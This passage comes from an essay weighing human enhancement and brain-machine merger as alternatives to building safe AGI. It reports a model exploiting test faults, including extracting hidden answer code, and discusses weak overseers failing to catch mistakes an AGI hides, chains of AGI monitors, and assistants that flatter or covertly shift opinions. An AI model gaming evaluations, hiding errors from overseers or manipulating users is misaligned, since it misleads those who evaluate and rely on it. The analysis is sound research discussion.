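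For AI, the best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its researchers give a model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and find out how long each task takes a skilled person. They then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. This measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

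METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models' hacking ability. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of hacking tasks they could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models did better than this trend predicted, though AISI could not say whether a faster trend had begun.

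| What researchers measured | Doubling time | Size after one year, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded with electrodes, over five decades | 7.4 years | 1.10 |
| Neurons recorded with electrodes, since 1990 | 5.2 years | 1.14 |
| Neurons recorded with imaging, since 1990 | 1.6 years | 1.54 |
| AI time horizon on software tasks, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 |
| AI time horizon on software tasks, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 |
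| Length of hacking tasks, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 |

The AI figures are less exact than they look. METR warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that range. Of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. Cotra (2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model, at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that correcting for errors in the task lengths might cut the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but it could not rule out any cut from zero to 60 per cent.

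Models also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving and becoming harder to measure.

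Others doubt that the tests reflect real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that test tasks are tidier than real ones because a computer has to be able to mark the answers. He cites data from inside OpenAI, where the length of research task that models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. This is a good reason to distrust the 89-day figure as a forecast, but a much weaker reason to think that enhanced humans could keep pace. Even if the length of task that models can complete doubled only every two years, it would still double three times as often as the number of neurons in Stevenson's latest estimate.

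A deeper problem with the comparison is that the two measures count different things. Recording more neurons gives an interface more data but doesn't make its user more intelligent. Stevenson and Kording found that each doubling of the number of neurons improved predictions of brain activity by only a roughly fixed amount. Doubling a model's horizon doesn't make it twice as intelligent either, and the horizon varies enormously with the kind of task. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, and puts one model's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. The neuron counts also come mostly from animals.

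A fair comparison would measure people and machines on the same tasks. Researchers could time people with and without an implant on METR's tasks every year and see how fast the implant's advantage grew. No such data exist, because nobody expects today's implants to make a programmer faster. The neuron counts show only that one necessary part of a merger has improved slowly for half a century.

### What humans add to a team

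People who use AI as an external tool don't need surgery to become more capable whenever the AI improves. They might keep pace with machines that way as long as a person with an AI could do better than the AI alone.

Chess players have the longest experience of teaming up with computers. Garry Kasparov, who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, played Veselin Topalov the following year in a match where both players could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had recently beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games. In 2005 two amateurs whose skill lay in managing chess programs used three computers to win an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, against teams that included grandmasters.

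This advantage did not last. Chess programs became so strong that a person who overruled one was more likely to introduce a mistake than to correct it. By the late 2010s, a human partner added little or nothing to the best programs in ordinary play. Humans thus remained useful for perhaps twenty years after a machine first beat the world champion. Chess is a narrow game with fixed rules, so the period might be longer in other work, but AI is also improving much faster now.

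Experiments in other fields show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

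| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with the AI's help, but on average the team did worse than the better partner alone. In one study, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right only 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they managed 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times.

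An AGI would be better than people at most tasks, so the last row of the table is the most relevant to whether enhanced humans could keep pace. The result in that row may depend on how the work is shared and on the type of task. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments divided the work in advance so that each partner did what it did best, and these showed a small gain that could have been due to chance. Teams did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at choosing between options. The results varied widely, and most of the experiments predate today's language models.

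Better communication may not be enough. In many experiments, people saw the AI's level of confidence or an explanation of its answer, but neither made a significant difference to the team's performance.

Newer studies suggest that people can also fail to benefit from much of an AI's ability. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 people descriptions of medical problems. Language models working alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than a control group who used sources of their choice. The same year, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on average when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The trial used models from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about programmers'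 speed today, but it shows that people can badly misjudge a tool's effect on their own work.

The best evidence that teams of humans and AI can succeed comes from AI developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data from the AI company Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. In informal polls, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Readers cannot check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

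If METR is right, people who work with AI can achieve much more than people who work without it. But the teams at Anthropic are using this advantage to build more capable AI, which is likely to require less of their help.

### Whether AI could speed up enhancement research

Supporters of enhancement can reply that AI will help biologists too. Kurzweil points to Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, which he says computers helped find in two days, and to AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. By his account, scientists had worked out about 170,000 protein shapes before AlphaFold 2, which added about 200 million. Similar help with brain implants might save decades of work.

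Moderna's vaccine also shows the limits of this reply. Regulators authorised it about eleven months after the company designed it, and most of that time went to manufacturing it and testing it on people. The bottleneck formula also applies to a brain implant that would normally need ten years of design and ten years of trials. If AI made the design work 1,000 times faster, the implant would still take just over ten years, about half the original time. Safety trials have to last long enough to reveal slow damage to the brain.

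AI research has fewer delays of this kind because its experiments run on computers. AI would therefore probably speed up AI research more than enhancement research, widening the gap between them.

An AGI might get around the trials by simulating the brain accurately or by designing something far safer than today's implants. People would then be letting the AGI alter the minds that were supposed to protect them from it. That would be safe only if the AGI already had good goals or if people could check its designs. Enhancement could still be a great benefit of Friendly AI, but it would come too late to be an alternative to it.

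### Overseers who are not equals

Perhaps humans don't need to match machines to supervise them. A parent can supervise a child who is better at mathematics, and a judge can rule on engineering without being an engineer. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but finding the primes from their product can be practically impossible. Enhanced people might be able to supervise an AGI much cleverer than themselves if it had to present its work in a form they could check.

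Stuart Armstrong proposed extending this with a chain of AGIs. As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe it, humans would check an AGI slightly more capable than themselves, that AGI would check a slightly more capable one, and so on up to a superintelligence. Armstrong admitted that the chain could break if one system misjudged the next. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that the first AGI in the chain must be trustworthy, and that building it may be no easier than building a trustworthy superintelligence.

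If humans supervise AGIs through a chain in which each AGI checks a more capable one, enhancing the humans would help, but perhaps not very much. Suppose each mind can reliably check another up to twice as capable as itself. Humans would then need a chain of ten AGIs to supervise one about 1,000 times as capable as they are. Doubling human ability would shorten the chain from ten to nine. The case for enhancement is stronger if ordinary people cannot reliably check even the first AGI but slightly more capable people could.

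The experiments on teams offer some support for using overseers who are weaker than the AI. People who were much worse than the AI at spotting fake reviews lowered its accuracy by only four percentage points. That loss might be worth accepting for a chance to stop a disaster. However, these people were right only 55 per cent of the time on their own, so they would have been poor at recognising which of the AI's decisions to stop. Nobody knows how capable an overseer would need to be to catch dangerous mistakes that an AGI is trying to hide.

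A human overseer who must approve each step also slows the machine down, as in the bottleneck calculation, and a developer in a race will want to remove the delay. Overseers who can't match the machines are therefore more useful when every developer must use them.

### What slowing AI would change

Governments could give enhancement more time by slowing AI down. How much this would help depends on whether they paused AI temporarily or permanently lowered its rate of growth.

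If enhancement doubled human ability every six years, which is far faster than anything yet achieved, and machine ability doubled every year, a ten-year pause in AI starting when the two were equal would leave humans about 3.2 times as capable as the machines. The machines would catch up two years after AI development resumed. The pause would therefore help only if it gave people time to do something lasting, such as solving the problem of Friendly AI.

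A permanent slowdown would help humans more. If machine ability also doubled only every six years, neither side would pull ahead until enhancement reached its ceiling. After that, people who kept their biological brains could keep pace only if there were a limit on machine ability too. If governments could enforce such a limit, they could also set it low enough that ordinary people did not need enhancing, though they might find it easier to agree on a higher one.

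AI progress was not slowing down in late 2026. METR's report on Anthropic came after the company's chief executive had called for a slower pace, according to Infobae. METR's evaluators saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the following twelve months, though they had changed their minds several times and were not confident.

### Whose pace counts

Even if some humans kept up with machines, most people might not. "Humans" could mean the most capable person alive, the average person or humanity as a whole, and a small enhancement programme would affect each differently. If surgeons merged 1,000 people with machines, making them equal to the best AGI, the most capable humans would keep pace, but the average person would be no better off.

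Machines would have a lasting advantage in numbers even if enhancement made human minds as good as theirs. An AGI's owner could add another copy by renting more computers. Each additional enhanced human would need an operation or, with embryo selection, a childhood, and either that person or their parents would have to agree to it.

Kurzweil expects access to brain links to widen as access to phones did. He recalls that very few people had a phone in 2005, while now nobody leaves home without one. But people can put a phone down or replace it, and they don't need a surgeon to install it. At his rate of one doubling a year, computing power would grow about a millionfold in the 20 years it might take for a brain link to spread from the first users to everyone else. Meanwhile, people without a link would fall behind both the machines and the people who had merged with them.

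His plan would put the extra capacity in remote computers, so someone who joined in the twentieth year could use the newest machines at once. Genetic enhancement could not offer latecomers this advantage, because a person born from a selected embryo would keep the same genes for life. But users would probably have to pay for computing power, so rich people could think with more of it than poor people. The company that ran the computers could also reduce or cut off anyone's access.

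The parity argument allows for some people to remain unenhanced, just as a society does not need every citizen to be a police officer. A large enough enhanced minority might restrain dangerous AGIs on everyone's behalf, provided it stayed benevolent. But employers who could hire merged workers would have little use for ordinary ones, so people who disliked the idea of merging might still accept implants to keep their jobs.

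## Whether enhanced humans would keep human values

Every argument for enhancing humans assumes that enhanced people would still care about everyone else. If they stopped, others might be slow to see the danger, because the enhanced people were once ordinary.

### Three tests and a pill for Gandhi

People who ask whether someone would be "the same" after an enhancement may be asking different questions. They may want to know whether the original person would survive as the enhanced mind, whether that mind would have the same goals, or, if its goals had changed, whether the earlier self would approve of them.

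An example from Yudkowsky shows how these tests can give different results. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die and can foresee that he would kill some if he took it. Yudkowsky uses the example to argue that minds normally protect their goals. But suppose someone hides the pill in Gandhi's food. He wakes up with the same body and memories, so he is the same person, but he now has a goal that would have horrified him the day before.

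| Case | Same person? | Same goals? | Would the earlier self approve of the goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi swallows the pill without knowing it | Yes | No | No |
| A computer runs an exact copy of Gandhi | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| John Newton, who commanded slave ships in the 1750s, attacks the slave trade in 1788 | Yes | No | Perhaps not |
| A tyrant becomes superintelligent and remains a tyrant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

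Other people's safety depends very little on the first test, since a killer with Gandhi's memories would be just as dangerous even if he were still Gandhi. The second test is too strict, because it counts Newton's conversion as a failure. The third allows moral growth, but only as much as the earlier self could appreciate, and the young Newton might have thought the older one a fool. The tyrant passes all three tests because none of them depends on whether his original goals were good. None of the tests applies to embryo selection, since there is no earlier self.

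People might accept an enhancement that would corrupt them, even though Gandhi refuses the pill. Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does and loses nothing by refusing it, whereas people offered a real enhancement may not know how it would change them, or may have to give up its benefits to refuse it.

### Extensions that work differently from a brain

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) describe an "exocortex", an artificial addition to the brain that might leave a person's values unchanged. It would join the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as smoothly as parts of the cortex join one another. They think this is possible because most of the cortex seems to use variations of one general method. When experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes of young kittens to the region that normally handles hearing, it began to represent what the kittens saw. An exocortex built on the same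 method would probably take months or years to learn the brain's signals, while the brain learned to interpret the exocortex.

Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that someone with such an extension might remain roughly human and keep their original values. They worry more about connecting a brain to programs very unlike it, which could substantially change how the original brain works. Engineers would be tempted to make such connections because the most capable AI systems do not copy the brain.

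An exocortex would extend only the cortex. Sotala and Valpola point out that a person who wanted to leave the biological brain behind would also need replacements for its other regions. Fear and attachment depend heavily on those regions, so a person with crude replacements might remember everything about a friend but no longer feel affection for them.

Kevin Warwick, an advocate of cyborgs, expected enhancement to change people's values. In 2002 surgeons implanted an array of 100 electrodes in a nerve in his arm, which let him control a robotic hand over the internet. The following year, in *Cyborg Morals, Cyborg Values, Cyborg Ethics*, he argued that someone whose mind was part human and part machine would have different values from ordinary people, and might come to regard them much as people regard farm animals. His own implant could not test this because it was in his arm rather than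 his brain. If he was right, merging with machines would produce minds that do not share ordinary human values, which is the danger it was supposed to prevent.

Sotala and Valpola also consider connecting brains to one another. An economist who joined with a physicist might notice a link between their fields that neither could see alone. Joining could also create trust, because each mind could check that the other shared its aims.

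But the joined mind might want things that neither person wanted before, and Sotala and Valpola say that nobody could predict these new preferences. Two people might join because both want to promote communism, and then find that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy could also deliberately build a flawed mind and send it to join a group. Gandhi could refuse his pill because he knew what it would do, but these volunteers couldn't know what joining would do to them.

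### Small steps and outsourced skills

Uploads could edit their own minds precisely and deeply, which Sotala and Yampolskiy describe as a new kind of danger. An upload might remove her capacity for boredom so that she can work longer, then notice that guilt about neglecting her friends still interrupts her. Removing the guilt seems like the same sort of improvement, but she is making that judgment with a mind that the first edit has already changed.

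The blogger Scott Alexander described this problem in 2012 with a variation on Yudkowsky's pill. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him slightly less reluctant to kill. He accepts because he could do a great deal of good with the money, and the slightly altered Gandhi then gets another offer. If each pill left him with 99 per cent of his previous reluctance, he would have about 37 per cent of his original reluctance after 100 pills. The original Gandhi would never have swallowed all 100 at once. Alexander's remedy is to choose a stopping point beforehand and arrange a heavy penalty for going past it.

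Uploads have a further remedy because an engineer could save an unedited copy of the mind, wake it after each change and let it veto the result. This would put the third test into practice. However, the copy might not understand a much more intelligent successor, and the successor could persuade it to agree. Rivals who skipped the procedure would also improve faster.

People might also give up parts of their minds without editing anything. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagines uploads who hand over their arithmetic to specialised modules, then the work of putting their thoughts into words, and finally decisions about their personal lives. Each module does its job better than the upload could. If the modules are not conscious, an upload who hands over enough work may end up experiencing nothing. Bostrom feared that people who preferred to do their own thinking would lose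 out to those who did not. He thought that only a single authority governing the whole world could stop such competition from determining what kind of minds survived.

### How copying changes a population

A population's values can change even if no individual's do. Suppose there are 1,000 uploads, and 999 of them refuse to be copied. The last one doesn't mind, and her employers double the number of her copies every month. After ten months there are 1,024 of her, already a majority. After 20 months there are more than a million, or 99.9 per cent of the population. All the uploads have kept their original goals, so they all pass the second and third tests. Gandhi's method of protecting his values doesn't help here, because the others become a minority by refusing to be copied.

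Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, argued that fast, cheap copying might again make evolution a powerful force in shaping human values. Employers would copy good workers who agreed to be copied, so most uploads would eventually be content with copying, would not mind deletion as long as another copy survived, and would have little interest in raising children in the traditional way. They would value life even when it was hard or short. Hanson expected wages to fall but total wealth to rise, and he was not especially alarmed.

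Selection among uploads would be far stronger than among people today. Talent now does little to determine whose traits spread, since a successful lawyer may have no children while someone on the minimum wage has three. An upload could spend its earnings on computers to run more copies of itself, which would need no childhood. Sotala and Valpola calculate that if the best worker in a field were a tenth of a percentage point better than the second best, employers might copy only the best one, millions of times.

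Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition among brain emulations would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. An ordinary emulated worker might refuse to be deleted at the end of a task, but a member of a superorganism would agree if that freed computing power for a more useful copy. The members of such a group could work together extremely well, which might help the world solve problems that governments now cannot. It would also make the group better at overriding everyone else's values.

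A law against copying people without a licence would greatly slow this process, although any country that ignored the law would gain an advantage. The process also applies mainly to uploads, because a person with an implant cannot be duplicated. The nearest equivalent for implants is an employer who hires only people willing to accept a particular device.

### Agar and Schneider on surviving a merger

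The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in *Humanity's End* (2010) against radical enhancement, by which he meant improving people's abilities far beyond anything now possible for humans. He held that being human makes some experiences valuable to people, and that radically enhanced people might no longer have any reason to value those experiences. They might be delighted with the result, but their approval would come from their new values rather than their old ones.

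Agar (2011) also objects, in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, that uploading might kill the person. He describes the choice as a bet on whether computers can be conscious. If they can, the upload gains a longer life and a far greater intellect. If they can't, as the philosopher John Searle argues, the person dies and an unconscious machine takes their place. Agar thinks that even someone who is 80 per cent sure that computers can be conscious should refuse to upload.

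With those odds, uploading is the better choice only if its benefits are worth more than a quarter of what the person would lose by dying. Agar argues that the loss would be enormous, because by then medicine may let people with biological brains live for many centuries. Someone who expected to die within a year would have much less to lose, and someone who shared Kurzweil's belief that uploads will be millions of times more intelligent than people might expect to gain more.

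Agar would accept artificial replacements for peripheral parts of the brain, such as those that process vision, but would stop well before the parts responsible for conscious thought. Anyone who followed his advice would still think consciously at biological speed and so could not keep pace with an AGI.

In *Artificial You* (2019), Susan Schneider doubts that a person could survive a full merger. Many supporters of merging believe that a person is a pattern of information, which could move from neurons to chips. Schneider replies that enhancement changes the pattern. By the supporters' own theory, the original person no longer exists if the pattern changes enough, and they have no principled way to say how much change that takes. She also thinks nobody knows yet whether chips could support consciousness.

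She and Joseph Corabi also object that an upload could stop existing in one place and start existing in another without crossing the space between. Chalmers answers that a university can move to another town this way by decree. He also imagines replacing a brain one neuron at a time, so that the person is 99 per cent biological, then 98 per cent, with no sudden moment when a copy appears. But he is not certain there are any deep facts about survival to discover.

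A merged mind could care about people whether or not it was still the original person, so doubts about whether the original person would survive merging are not evidence that the merged mind would be dangerous. But those doubts may affect who volunteers. Cautious people would have the most reason to refuse, so the first to merge would be people who worry less about irreversible risks.

### When the machine half has goals

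The values of the human half may matter less than those of the machine half, which would supply most of a merged mind's ability. This creates a circular problem for anyone who proposes merger as an alternative to Friendly AI:

1. A merged mind can match an AGI only if its machine half is about as capable as an AGI.
2. If the machine half has its own goals, or steers what the person thinks, the merged mind's conduct will depend on it.
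3. Merger is therefore safe only if engineers can already build a machine that capable and make it safe.

The last step is the problem of Friendly AI, which merger was supposed to avoid.

A true merger seems to rule out keeping the person firmly in charge. According to Sotala and Valpola, areas of the cortex often have several possible interpretations of their input, and the one that gets more support from other areas wins. An exocortex could integrate with the brain only by joining this competition, with each able to influence the outcome in the other, so the machine would have some power to steer the person's attention. Sotala and Valpola add that having an exocortex do part of one's thinking would not feel like anything in particular, because people are unaware of where in the brain their thoughts take place. The person might therefore have no way to tell when the machine was steering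 their attention.

The best reply is that the machine half could start out blank. If it learned everything from the brain it was attached to, it might absorb that person's values along with their memories. The brain's two hemispheres provide some support for this idea. Each can have its own preferences after surgeons separate them, but a person whose hemispheres are connected usually acts as one person. A brain and a machine might come to share aims in the same way.

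But the halves of a brain share genes, hormones and many deeper structures. A machine half that became thousands of times larger than the brain would also learn most of what it knew after the brain had stopped being its main source of information. The reply might work for a modest extension. Engineers building one that could compete with an AGI would need some assurance about how its values would develop as it grew, and research on Friendly AI is an attempt to provide that.

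### A machine half without goals

Engineers might avoid this circularity by giving the machine half no goals. An implant that did arithmetic or sharpened vision would be much like a pocket calculator, which has no goals. A person with the implant would be no more likely to turn against others than a person with a calculator.

It is harder to be sure that a part which selects information would preserve its owner's values. For example, a memory implant might store everything its owner experiences and retrieve whatever is most relevant. It would need a rule for judging relevance. If that rule slightly favours memories with strong emotions, the owner may recall every insult from an old friend but few of the kindnesses, and may gradually come to hate him. The hatred would be an unintended effect of the rule, but the owner would regard it as a reasonable response to the facts.

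A planning module would have even more influence. If a person asked it how to make a company grow, it might evaluate a million plans and present three. The person would choose only among those three, and the module's ranking would have eliminated the rest, perhaps including the only honest plan. Its builders would have to specify what makes a plan good, so they would still face the problem of describing human values.

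Parts without goals therefore avoid the objection only while they do simple work. Calculators and sharper eyes would not let anyone keep up with an AGI. Parts that plan, judge and invent might, but they need good values.

### Who else could control the implant

Even a perfectly designed machine half could fall under someone else's control. In 2008 Daniel Halperin and colleagues used radio equipment in a laboratory to read patient details from a heart defibrillator, change its settings and make it deliver a shock. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers because attackers within radio range might have been able to reprogram them. Nobody was known to have been harmed by such an attack.

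Brain devices carry another risk because they may reveal or affect thoughts. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed volunteers images such as bank cards and faces while a cheap headset recorded their brain activity. The recordings reduced the uncertainty in guessing private facts, such as which bank a person used, by roughly 15 to 40 per cent. Laurie Pycroft and colleagues (2016) called the unauthorised control of brain implants "brainjacking" and warned that someone who took over a deep brain stimulator might cause its owner pain or alter their emotions and impulses.

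These devices are far simpler than the link Kurzweil expects. An attacker who controlled a planning module could change what its owner thought of doing, and the owner might sincerely defend the resulting plans. Uploads would be even more vulnerable. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe an attacker who seizes the computer running an upload and replaces the upload with a mind loyal to the attacker. With enough stolen personal information, the replacement could impersonate the original. A flaw in widely used software might let one attacker do this to much of the population very quickly.

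Good engineering can reduce the danger. An implant might accept updates only after a delay and with its owner's consent, or keep its connection to the outside world physically separate from the parts that stimulate the brain. But Kurzweil's plan puts the artificial neurons on remote computers, so it needs a permanent connection. A hostile AGI would be an unusually capable attacker, and that connection would give it a direct route into the minds of merged people who opposed it.

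### Drugs and electrodes that change what people want

No one has merged with a machine, but doctors have altered the brains of many patients and recorded what happened to their desires. The clearest evidence comes from dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate the brain chemical dopamine and help people with Parkinson's disease move. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported that they had interviewed 3,090 patients at 46 clinics and found compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour or eating in 17.1 per cent of those taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9 per cent of the others.

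A survey at a single moment cannot show that the drugs caused the compulsive behaviour, since doctors may have prescribed them to patients who already differed from the others. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues (2018) therefore followed about 400 patients for up to five years. Among patients who started without compulsive behaviour, about 52 per cent of those who had ever taken a dopamine agonist developed it within five years, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not. The behaviour gradually faded in patients who stopped taking the drugs.

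A treatment intended for movement changed what many people pursued, and sometimes this did their families great harm. The patients were the same people by any ordinary standard. Whether their values changed is less clear, because a man who gambles away his savings and is ashamed of it may still care about his family as much as before, though his earlier self would not have approved of the gambling. The result applies best to devices that affect the brain's reward system, and is weak evidence about an implant that reads signals for moving a cursor.

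Researchers disagree much more about deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes deep in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease and some psychiatric disorders. Michael Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) interviewed 29 Parkinson's patients before and after surgery. Although their movement had improved, 19 said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves. In 2018 Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found very little original evidence for the frequent claim that stimulation changes personality. They thought ethicists had built a large debate on a handful of cases.

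Both findings can be true. Nineteen patients in one small group might feel strange because they were suddenly well after years of illness, or because doctors had changed their drugs. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate the effects of these changes from the effects of the current.

A few individual cases are harder to dismiss. Mariska Mantione and colleagues (2014) described a man who began to love Johnny Cash's music after surgeons implanted a stimulator in his brain to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. When the battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

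Albert Leentjens and colleagues (2004) reported a more serious case. Stimulation let a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease move, but it also made him manic, and he ran up large debts. Without it he was rational but confined to bed. The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. His manic self failed the second test but arguably passed the third, because his earlier self accepted becoming manic in exchange for being able to move. People offered great intelligence might accept a similar change in themselves, which would also affect their relatives and neighbours.

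### AI assistants that shift opinions

AI assistants already influence what people believe, even though they stay outside the brain. In 2026 Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues. Some used an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. Their opinions moved towards that side, and most did not notice the bias. Reading similar suggestions as ordinary text had less effect. Warning people about the bias, beforehand or afterwards, did not prevent the shift.

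This is the closest available parallel to the machine half of a merged mind, because the assistant completed sentences that the writers had started. People usually know when they are listening to someone else's argument, but words that appear in the middle of a sentence they are writing are easier to mistake for their own.

Conversation can also change people's views. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive. About 40 per cent of the effect of talking to one of the models remained a month later. The models persuaded mostly by offering a lot of information, and changing someone's mind with good arguments is not corruption. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

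An assistant can affect conduct as well as opinions. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI. Those whose AI flattered them became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers higher and were more willing to use that AI again. Market competition could therefore favour brain-linked machines that flatter their owners and make them behave slightly worse.

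These experiments measured views about particular issues and disputes, and a person can change their mind about a policy while still caring about the same things. The participants also spent only a short time with the AI and could walk away from it. A merged person could not walk away, and small influences might add up over years, or they might cancel out or stop working once people got used to them. Researchers have not run an experiment long enough to find out.

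### Whether each generation does this anyway

Hanson's general reply to worries about changing values is that older and younger generations have often disagreed, and he sees the conflict between people and their machine successors as more of the same. In Gallup polls, Americans' approval of marriage between black and white people rose from 4 per cent in 1958 to 94 per cent in 2021. Freezing human values in 1958 would have prevented this change. Many people at the time would have been appalled by it, but most people now think it one of the better things to have happened since.

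His reply shows that change alone is no reason to reject enhancement. A world of uploads who enjoy different music and kinds of family might be good. But Sotala and Yampolskiy would consider the loss of nearly everything people value for its own sake a catastrophe.

Generational change is a poor guide to whether enhanced humans would keep human values, because every generation starts with the same kind of brain. Children may reject their parents' religion and politics, but they still laugh, fall in love and mind being lonely. Brain extensions and edited minds could change those things too. The change would also be faster. Americans took 63 years to change their minds about marriage, while in the upload scenario, those who didn't mind being copied went from one in a thousand to a majority in ten months.

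Old people also have some protection that unenhanced people might lack. Hanson suggests that older generations can use contracts to pay younger ones to preserve certain loyalties, and that people might live beside machines as pensioners live beside workers. Chalmers answers that much more powerful machines would have little to gain from such payments, and cites what happened when invaders met indigenous societies. The same applies to enhanced humans if they become much more powerful than unenhanced people. Pensioners are safer partly because workers expect to grow old themselves, whereas enhanced people would never expect to become unenhanced.

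### A human start and what people do with power

A second reply, and the case for augmentation, is that any approach has to start from some set of values, and a human being's may be the safest available. Most people already care about suffering, whereas a machine will lack that concern if its designer forgets to include it.

Salamon makes a more modest version of this reply in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. She argues that a world with emulated brains would not be a stable end state, but that emulations might help to build a safe AI. On her view, the emulations' values would have to last only until that AI was ready, and small changes that would be disastrous over a thousand years might do little harm over ten.

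Ordinary human values have not always protected people from those in power. Mao Zedong had an unmodified brain, and his Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. He could not copy himself or think faster than his rivals, and he needed millions of others to carry out his orders, while a superintelligent ruler might not need anyone else.

Careful selection of the people to be enhanced would exclude the obviously cruel, but it might not be enough. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) let volunteers divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more freedom to choose were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. In a second experiment with 240 people, those who had scored well for honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time. The sums were small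 and the followers were strangers, so the results don't show how a carefully chosen person would treat the human race. They do suggest that good behavior among equals is weak evidence of how someone will behave once they are more powerful than everyone else.

The comparison with a designed AI also depends on how reliably designers can give a machine the goals they intend. If they had an even chance of producing a machine indifferent to people, a kind and careful human would be a much better starting point, even allowing for the effects of power. If they learned to inspect and correct a machine's goals, the human would look less favorable, because nobody can yet inspect and correct the goals in a brain.
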